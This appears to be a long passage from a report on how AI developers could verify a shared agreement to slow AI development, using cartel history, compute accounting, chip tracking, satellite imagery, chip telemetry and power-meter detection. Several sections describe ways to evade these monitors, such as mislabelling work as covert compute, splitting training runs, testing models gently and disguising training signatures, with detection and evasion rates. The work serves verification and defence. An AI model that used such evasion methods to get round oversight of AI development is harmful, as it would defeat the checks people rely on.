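Other cartels gave the job to a specialist. Most members of the European cartonboard cartel reported their orders, production, sales and use of capacity to Fides, a company in Zurich, which returned only combined figures. A firm could use these to calculate its own market share and see whether it was losing ground, but it could not see individual rivals' figures or tell which of them were gaining.

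AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that took over this kind of work from Fides in the early 1990s, went further. For a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, it collected sales figures and calculated how far each member had deviated from its agreed share. It kept the original agreement in its safe and reimbursed members' travel costs so that their accounts would not show the meetings. The European Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000 in 2003, because punishing a firm that did not sell the product was new. In 2009 the Commission fined it €348,000 for similar work in two other cartels, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2015. Anyone who monitored an unlawful agreement among AI developers could face the same liability.

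A government can also provide the monitoring by accident. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would shop around. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the published grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They thought that neither an upturn in construction nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They favoured the explanation that sellers could now see one another's discounts and had less reason to offer them. This is a single episode without a proper control group, but it fits the theory well.

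Competition authorities have since restricted some disclosures for this reason. In container shipping, for example, the European Commission had the lines stop announcing non-binding plans for future price increases (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

Members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, have lived with open cheating for years. OPEC and its allies set limits on output and judge compliance by estimates from outside agencies and consultancies, because members have a motive to under-report. The members choose these sources, and in 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency. In July 2024 OPEC published plans by Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia to make up for overproduction in the first half of the year. Iraq had exceeded its limit by an average of about 197,000 barrels a day, or 5%, and Kazakhstan by about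 103,000, or 7%. Kazakhstan later exceeded its limit by even more, pumping about 1.85 million barrels a day in March 2025 against a limit of 1.47 million. Detection worked, but the penalty was a promise to produce less later, and nobody could make Kazakhstan keep it.

Cartels of states are an imperfect guide to cartels of companies. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, leave OPEC out of their survey of the evidence because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence, and have different means of enforcement from companies.

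### How long cartels last and why they end

The cartels that Levenstein and Suslow did include lasted about five years on average, but the spread was wide. Many collapsed within a year, while others went on for decades. A cartel in aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate. The survey also compares what brought cartels down. The first four rows here come from samples of international cartels, and the last from detailed histories of 19 industries:

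| Sample | Cartel episodes | Cheating or disagreement | New entrants or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819–1964, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% |
| 1819–1964, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% |
| 1888–1984 | 54 | 33% | 33% |
| 1920–1939 | 71 | 24% | 16% |
| Industry histories | 50 | Cheating: under 10%; bargaining: about 25% | Over a third |

The large samples group secret cheating with open disagreements, such as those over market shares. The industry histories separate the two, and cheating ended only three of their episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the episodes, and wars and legal action ended about another quarter. Much of what the large samples attribute to "cheating or disagreement" may therefore have been disagreement.

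Levenstein and Suslow suspect that cheating ended few cartels because the successful ones had invested so much in detecting it, so the small number doesn't show that monitoring is unimportant. Severe punishment seems to have done less than monitoring to hold cartels together. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), they found that international cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up without any action by the authorities. Cartels already in trouble probably retaliate more, so the punishment may be as much a result of the trouble as a cause of it.

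Patience also seems to matter, as the theory predicts. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, analysed the more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, presumably because firms then cared less about future profits.

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught or that had no need to hide. Prosecutors chose many of the samples, and nobody knows how the cartels they missed compare. This selection probably makes formal monitoring look more common than it is. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) explains that American courts in practice want evidence that firms communicated, and that unusual prices are rarely enough. A cartel with scorecards and quarterly meetings leaves such evidence, while firms that coordinate silently do not.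 The effect on duration is harder to guess, because short-lived cartels may leave no trace and the most stable ones may never come to light. Historians also prefer industries with long or eventful pasts, and in their industry histories the mean cartel duration was 14 years but the median was only six.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could copy several of these practices. Members of a safety cartel could send their figures to a neutral body, hear the accused before acting, and answer a small breach with a small penalty. They would also need a way to revise the cartel's terms, since cartels broke up over bargaining more often than over secret cheating. Developers that differ in size and in how much computing power they own would have many terms to negotiate.

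They could also try to remove the opportunity to cheat. Cartels in seven of the 19 industries sold through a joint agency, so members did not set their own prices, and most of these cartels were among the more successful. The closest equivalent in AI would be a shared facility for the largest training runs. Members would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, and they would still have to check that nobody had enough chips elsewhere to train alone.

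Output is harder to measure in AI. One tonne of lysine is as good as another, but the same amount of compute produces a better model as methods improve, so a developer could stay under a compute cap and still pull ahead. Truthful reporting in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model also depends on members being able to roughly predict total sales. Lysine producers had some idea of how much their customers would buy. Demand for training has no such natural ceiling, and chip supply is a poor substitute because developers also use chips to serve customers.

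The chemical cartels could also undo a breach. Because sales recurred, a firm that had sold too much one year could buy from its rivals the next, which put everyone roughly back where they started. A developer that carried out a forbidden training run could compensate the others, but it would still have the model.

Members of a safety cartel would also differ from price-fixers in motivation. Price-fixers saw the benefit of their agreement in their monthly revenue. Members of a safety cartel would benefit mainly from accidents that did not happen, which they cannot observe, but they would see the cost of holding back in their accounts.

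Rapid change also makes collusion harder. Levenstein and Suslow cite the economist George Symeonidis's finding that collusion is most likely in markets with moderate growth and less likely in fast-growing ones, where the future is uncertain and newcomers arrive. The Sugar Institute lost ground to outsiders even in a mature industry. Foreign refined sugar rose from under 0.5% of American consumption to 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% by 1933.

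Many successful cartels also needed several attempts. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the one that followed in 1906 lasted 50 years. AI developers might not get as many tries, because a member that cheated during a failed first attempt could gain a lead that the others never closed.

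## What would count as cheating on a compute cap, a pause or a speed limit

The lysine cartel set its quotas in tonnes, so a producer that sold more than its quota had plainly broken the rules. AI developers would first have to agree on what to count, and their choice would largely determine how much cheating they could detect. They have made little progress on this. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

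Developers could promise at least five kinds of restraint, and each would leave different evidence:

| Restraint | What the members measure | Who holds the data | Likely disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each training run | Operations used in one run | The developer | Which operations count, and where a run ends |
| Cap on total compute per period | Chip-hours, sorted by purpose | The developer | Which work makes models more capable |
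| Pause after a failed evaluation | Test results, then whether work has stopped | The developer or an outside tester | What counts as failing, and who else must stop |
| Delay on releases | The date on which outsiders get access | Everyone | Whether a limited preview is a release |
| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Time between training a model and using it for research | The developer | When training ended, and which research counts |

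### Counting the compute in a training run

Developers can count training compute from the size of the model or from the hardware. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which developers split into tokens, pieces of about a word or less. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

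A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts its pretraining data at 15.6 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

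An inspector who knows nothing about the model can work from the hardware instead:

**compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act include this method, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses it.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. The same number of Nvidia's newer B200s, which peak at 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take 13 days.

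If the members set a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> and reported once a year, the report would arrive too late to stop a run that broke the cap. A developer with the H100s could fit 12 such runs into the year. A report every two weeks would reveal the run before it had used half the compute the cap allowed. Late discovery could still deter cheating, but only if the members could punish the cheater hard enough afterwards, and a lead gained in secret might prevent them from doing so.

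Utilisation is harder to establish than the number of chips or the running time. If an inspector knew only that 100,000 H100s had run for 29 days, the total would be about 7.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 50%. The same evidence would fit both compliance and cheating. Chips also work faster at lower precision, so the members would have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

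Even honest developers could disagree about how much compute a run used. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes pretraining runs that used about 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the standard formula's 6, mainly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate, a run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the standard formula would actually use 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the cap. This 39% gap is larger than the 20% by which the cheating developer exceeded the compliant one in the earlier example of a monitor. The members could avoid such disputes by agreeing on one counting method in advance.

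### What a cap on training runs misses

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a cap for governments to adopt. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict, since they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The 100,000 H100s in the example would reach the limit in seven hours, so the agreement also depends on controlling hardware. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

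A developer could get round a cap on the compute used in each training run by splitting one run into several. For example, it could stop just below the limit and later resume training the same model under a new name. To prevent this, the members would have to count all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used to train every earlier model it was developed from.

A cap on pretraining alone would leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. For each token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2 operations per parameter to write it, 2 for a pass through a reference copy of the model and 6 for a full training step. A developer that counted only the training step would leave out 4 of those 10 operations, or 40% of the work. Grading also takes compute. In each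 reinforcement learning stage described in *Thomson*, another model scored the answers, which required 32 extra chips throughout.

The line between training stages is also becoming less clear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that mixed text from an earlier stage into reinforcement learning. A member that did this could dispute which part of the run the cap covered.

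Developers can also train on synthetic data written by other models, or use distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) includes the teacher's computation in the total when the teacher scores every token the student trains on. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, the total is 26 operations per student parameter per token, and counting only the 6 from the student's training would miss 77% of them.

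Distillation may also need very little data. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, the distillation data for DeepSeek-R1 consisted of about 800,000 samples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total about one two-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Llama 3.

The members would have to decide whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model toward its student's total. If they did, every small model derived from a very large one could exceed the cap. If they did not, a member could stay under the cap by training a student on a model that an outsider had trained.

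A training cap also doesn't cover inference, the compute used to run finished models. With more inference, a developer can let a model think for longer or run many copies of it as researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites findings by METR, an AI safety non-profit, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

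Better training methods weaken a fixed cap over time. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, so they would restrict some AI research. Suppose that better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year. After two years, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would allow models that would have taken 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the start. The members could keep lowering the cap, but each would know more than the others about its own discoveries and would have a reason to understate them.

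### Caps on total compute

A cap on a developer's compute over a whole period could cover all of these activities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that starting such a cap in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year.

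Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

Public evidence on how frontier developers divide their compute is thin, because they do not publish audited figures of this kind. Larsen and Dean offer an illustrative breakdown from 2026:

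| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers in ways that feed back into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities research includes running experiments, producing training data and the models that help with this work, so a cap on large training runs would affect only part of the 64%. In this example, a company would have to cut the share that improves its models from 66% to 15%.

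The main disputes would be over how to classify the work. Larsen and Dean count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that this is hard to define precisely. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could improve both its safety and its usefulness. A company could exploit this ambiguity to create covert compute, which is computing work that a member hides from monitors or misdescribes to them. It could do this even in a data centre that monitors know about, by mislabelling the work. As a check, Larsen and Dean would have companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that they had labelled as not improving capabilities.

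A supplement to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* concedes that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argues that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%. A percentage cap would also let a company that doubled its total compute double its research on capabilities.

Even so, limiting research has an advantage over delaying training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if developers delay only the runs, they will build up a "software overhang" of better methods they have not yet used. Progress could then come in a burst when training resumes.

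### Pauses after a failed evaluation

A compute cap applies all the time, but developers could also agree to stop only when a model proves dangerous. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind, called coordinated pausing. As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
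3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models and publications.
4. During the pause, developers analyse the dangerous capabilities and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

If a failed test triggers a pause, monitors would have to establish that a model had failed and then that every member had stopped the relevant work. A developer could cheat before the pause began by not testing its best model, by testing an early version or by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The leading developer would have the most to lose from a failure, so it would have the most reason to test gently, while one that had fallen behind might welcome a failure that halted its rivals.

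Test results are also often unclear. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that, based on preliminary evaluations of a model's cyber capabilities, the company "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". An agreement that required a pause only after a failed test would need a rule for whether such a result counted as a failure. Members would also argue over which models were "similar" and which research was "related".

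Companies' own promises to pause can be even vaguer. One company promised to "pause development when necessary", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised it for giving too little detail about what would trigger the pause. Nobody could detect a breach of that promise, since the company alone would decide when a pause was necessary.

Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of their scheme, which carry different antitrust risks. In the weakest, developers make no commitment and face only public pressure to pause, so a developer that carried on would break no agreement. Developers could also sign a contract with one another and hire a third party to run the tests. Or each could sign separately with the same auditor, who would test all their frontier models and tell the other developers when a model failed. Finally, governments could require pauses by law. A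 shared auditor would make failures harder to hide, because the developer would no longer be the first to learn the result. But the auditor would need to know about every model, including unannounced ones.

### Delays to releases

A release date is the easiest of these restraints to check, because customers can see when a model becomes available. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company's tools for spotting misuse improve. If rivals made the same promise to one another, they would still dispute whether a preview for selected customers broke it, and whether an update to an old model counted as a new one.

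Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times. It is much harder for outsiders to tell when a company's staff start using a new model than when the model goes on sale.

### Speed limits on AI that improves AI

Amodei addressed internal use in the November essay, which set out five principles for legislation. The first three are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Monitors could check fairly easily whether a developer had written an assessment, submitted a model for testing or admitted evaluators, if they knew the model existed. The other two would slow development directly and be harder to check.

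Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit. It would distinguish routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter training data, from full recursive self-improvement. During a waiting period, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The waiting period would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

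To verify a waiting period measured in days, the members would have to agree on when it began. Developers often save and use versions of a model before its training is complete. A developer could use a nearly finished version before the waiting period began, or declare the training finished and then continue it under another name. It could also release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

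The purpose of the research would be just as contentious. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. Monitors would therefore have to know whether staff were using the model and what they were using it for.

The evidence would be in the company's internal logs. According to Lifland, monitors would need to distinguish internal work from customers' work, confirm that no internal job was running the restricted model, and account for every chip. They would also have to check that nobody was doing the research through the version sold to customers and bringing the results back, or using a rival's newer model instead. A speed limit therefore requires much of the same accounting as a cap on total compute.

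The members could also write the limit as a lag or a freeze, which Lifland and a colleague distinguish in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). Under a lag, developers may do research only with models that are at least a certain age, or no more capable than the ones they had that long ago. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed level of capability. Monitors could enforce a lag based on age if they had reliable dates for the models, but to enforce a freeze they would have to agree on a measure of capability.

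The more a wait slows other firms, the more a firm gains by cheating on it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays were two and four weeks. These model estimates are uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A rule limited to "significantly" better models would probably slow progress less.

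Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Monitors would have to measure both capability and safety. They have some tools for measuring capability. Parekh reports that Amodei praised a new OpenAI metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But there is no agreed unit of safety, so a developer and its rivals could accept every test result and still disagree about whether its precautions had improved enough to match its model's capabilities.

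The rule would be especially hard to apply to training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Monitors would have to rely on forecasts or interrupt a run to test the unfinished model. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute to such thresholds, and thinks disputed judgements about what to block are probably unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

An escape clause could make any of these limits harder to enforce. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer commit not to advance faster than it safely can, unless that would leave it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". A cautious firm might refuse to sign without such an exception. But a member that wanted to speed up could then justify it by accusing a rival of carelessness, and the monitors would have to judge the rival's conduct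 before they could tell whether anyone had cheated.

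## How hidden training could be detected from chips, power and data centres

A developer could secretly break a compute cap by training on chips that the monitors do not know it has, or by training at a known site and describing the work as something else. Monitors can look for unknown chips from outside, by tracking chip sales and studying satellite images. Catching mislabelled work requires records or measurements from the site itself, and therefore usually the owner's consent.

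Researchers have mostly studied these methods for agreements between governments, which can compel companies to hand over records and can use intelligence agencies. A group of AI developers can do neither, so its members would have to rely on public evidence, information suppliers are willing to share, and the access they grant one another.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to count than most goods because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If the manufacturers cooperated, an authority could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. Koopmanschap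 and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips, since governments could halt production as a last resort. Registration at the factory would not find chips that had already been sold.

Outsiders without factory records have to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The institute then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, and checks the results against what each customer spent on equipment.

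Koopmanschap and Barten use this data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company and another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten suspect that about a million would stay unaccounted for after further work. A million H100s would take about three days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, compared with 29 days for the 100,000 in the earlier example. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but the count alone cannot rule out a hidden cluster large enough to break the cap.

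Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, but leaves those chips out of its totals.

Who owns chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and Google divides its chips between its own researchers, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* could therefore only estimate that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is larger than the computing power of any AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of.

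### Finding data centres

Anyone who can buy satellite images can look for large data centres without the owners' consent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of these sites describes how analysts find leads in news reports, company announcements and building permits, then confirm them with satellite images. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

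The analysts use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from this they work out how much power the computers draw:

**computing power draw = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the number of chips, the analysts divide the result by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit.

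Epoch AI expects about 80% of estimates of a data centre's power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw roughly a kilowatt, so within that margin an estimate of 100 MW could correspond to between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It omits many smaller sites and some outside the United States. Some of Amazon's buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling.

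Satellites are most useful for early warning. A large site takes many months to build, and free images are taken often enough to show when a company clears the land. Rivals could therefore learn of a new site well before anyone trained a model there.

How small a site can be before satellites miss it matters a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The table combines their description of each size with the training times that follow from the earlier example, at 40% utilisation:

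| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 80 years | 10 months |

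Satellites would therefore be quite useful for policing a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to exceed it, but they would be nearly useless for the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues propose. A cheater would also need a smaller site as training methods improved. If the compute required halved every year, as in the earlier example, a run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,250 in three years.

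These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

Electricity records can help find hidden data centres if the utility shares them. A data centre draws a large, steady load, unlike an office. But the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady loads. A 0.1 MW site would blend in with millions of ordinary commercial customers.

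Neither images nor electricity bills show what the chips are working on. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The largest site by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three days, and overhead images from those days would look the same as images from any others.

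### Records held by cloud providers

A company that rents chips to AI developers has to track how many each one uses and for how long. A few firms hold most of these records. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their records could replace much of the guesswork about how many chips each developer uses.

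*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal that cloud providers should serve as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. In a safety cartel, each member could authorise its providers to report its total chip-hours to a neutral body, which would need no new technology.

Such totals would not show whether a customer used 100,000 chips for a month to train a model or to answer questions from the public. A developer could also spread its work over several providers, which would then have to pool their figures to see its full size. The sellers in Stigler's model likewise did better by combining information about lost customers.

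Some providers would be unreliable sources because they would be reporting on themselves. Google owns the chips that Google DeepMind uses, and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 2. Even an independent provider earns more when its customers use more computing power, so it has little reason to look closely at what they do with it.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Once monitors know where the chips are, they must work out what the chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep logs of their activity, which inspectors could check against the training a developer declared. More recent experiments have tried to recognise training from simpler measurements that reveal nothing about a company's data or models.

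Training differs physically from other computing work because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as answering a user and repeats the same cycle of steps many thousands of times.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these differences show up in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. They used the recordings to train a classifier made of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a chip is training a model.

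The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. That false alarm rate is too high to act on a single reading, because a chip that did no training would still set off about 88 false alarms over the 2,880 readings in a day.

Disguises made training harder to detect, but the classifier still caught most of it. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. It caught an average of 92% for kinds of disguise it had never seen. The hardest, at 43%, was one of two that the researchers designed after studying how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier caught 87% of the other, but only 59% of one disguise from the first round. Disguises that spread training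 over several chips were the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging for monitors because frontier training uses thousands of chips.

However, the experiments used at most eight chips at a time, all of them Nvidia models. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A company that controls its own chips could send false readings, so monitors would need chips with tamper-resistant hardware to take, sign and send the real ones. Rahman and Tajdari describe this hardware as a requirement that others still have to meet.

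### Recognising training from the power supply

A meter on the site's power cable avoids that problem because the monitor can own and seal it. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their combined power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can track a faint signal even as its frequency drifts.

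The study had no measurements from a real site, so it used simulated ones. About 90% of the simulated site's computing power went to one main job, either a large training run or answering users, while several small training jobs ran in the background. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

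Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. The method still caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. Only one kind of concealment worked well, and they studied two versions of it over a full day:

| | Weaker version (σ<sub>G</sub> = 0.7) | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute periods that escape detection | 55% | 73% |
| Runs flagged within an hour | 68% | 44% |
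| Runs flagged within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs flagged within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

These figures for whole runs come with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per site per day. The often-quoted result that the meter flags 68% of hidden runs within an hour and all of them within six applies only to the weaker version. A developer that knew about both versions would choose the stronger one, which hides more and costs less. Nearly all of the 13% of runs that went undetected all day would have escaped this test no matter how long it continued.

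Concealment slows training considerably in either case. With an overhead of 93%, a run that would have taken 29 days takes about 56, which leaves more time for an employee to report it or for satellite images or an audit to reveal signs of it. But the overhead estimates come from a model with only 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether they hold for models thousands of times larger.

For a safety cartel, the meter's most serious limitation is that it detects a rhythm but cannot distinguish allowed training from forbidden training. It would suit a pause, during which a site should only be serving customers. Under a compute cap, members could still do smaller training runs, and the meter would detect those too. Some innocent work also has a training-like rhythm. The test would not cover training that did not proceed in regular steps, or whose rhythm fell outside the range the meter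 searched.

### How much work a power meter can miss

To enforce a cap, monitors have to know how much computing a site did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that electricity use is a poor way to measure this, even though every operation uses energy.

Electricity use is an imprecise measure of computing because operations differ in how much energy they use. On Nvidia's A100 chip, one operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even if the monitor knows which number format the declared work used, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19. A given amount of electricity could therefore have powered the declared work alone, or the declared work and a good deal more.

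Kimpson and colleagues express the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot exclude as a fraction β of everything the machine could have done in that time:

**β = the smaller of h(r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>)/r<sub>hidden</sub> + b and (1 − h)γ**

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work uses between r<sub>low</sub> and r<sub>high</sub> of energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least r<sub>hidden</sub>. b allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The first expression is a limit on energy. The second is a limit on time, since hidden work has to fit into the remaining capacity. Hidden work can run γ times as fast as the declared work.

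In the worst case, h is 0.42. With the measured values, the energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. A meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity, though real schedules may never reach this theoretical ceiling. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could explain.

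This study calculates how much hidden computation meter readings could never rule out, so it doesn't report a detection rate or false alarm rate. Its upper limit counts all arithmetic, including some too trivial to train a model. Useful work takes more energy, so less of it could be hidden.

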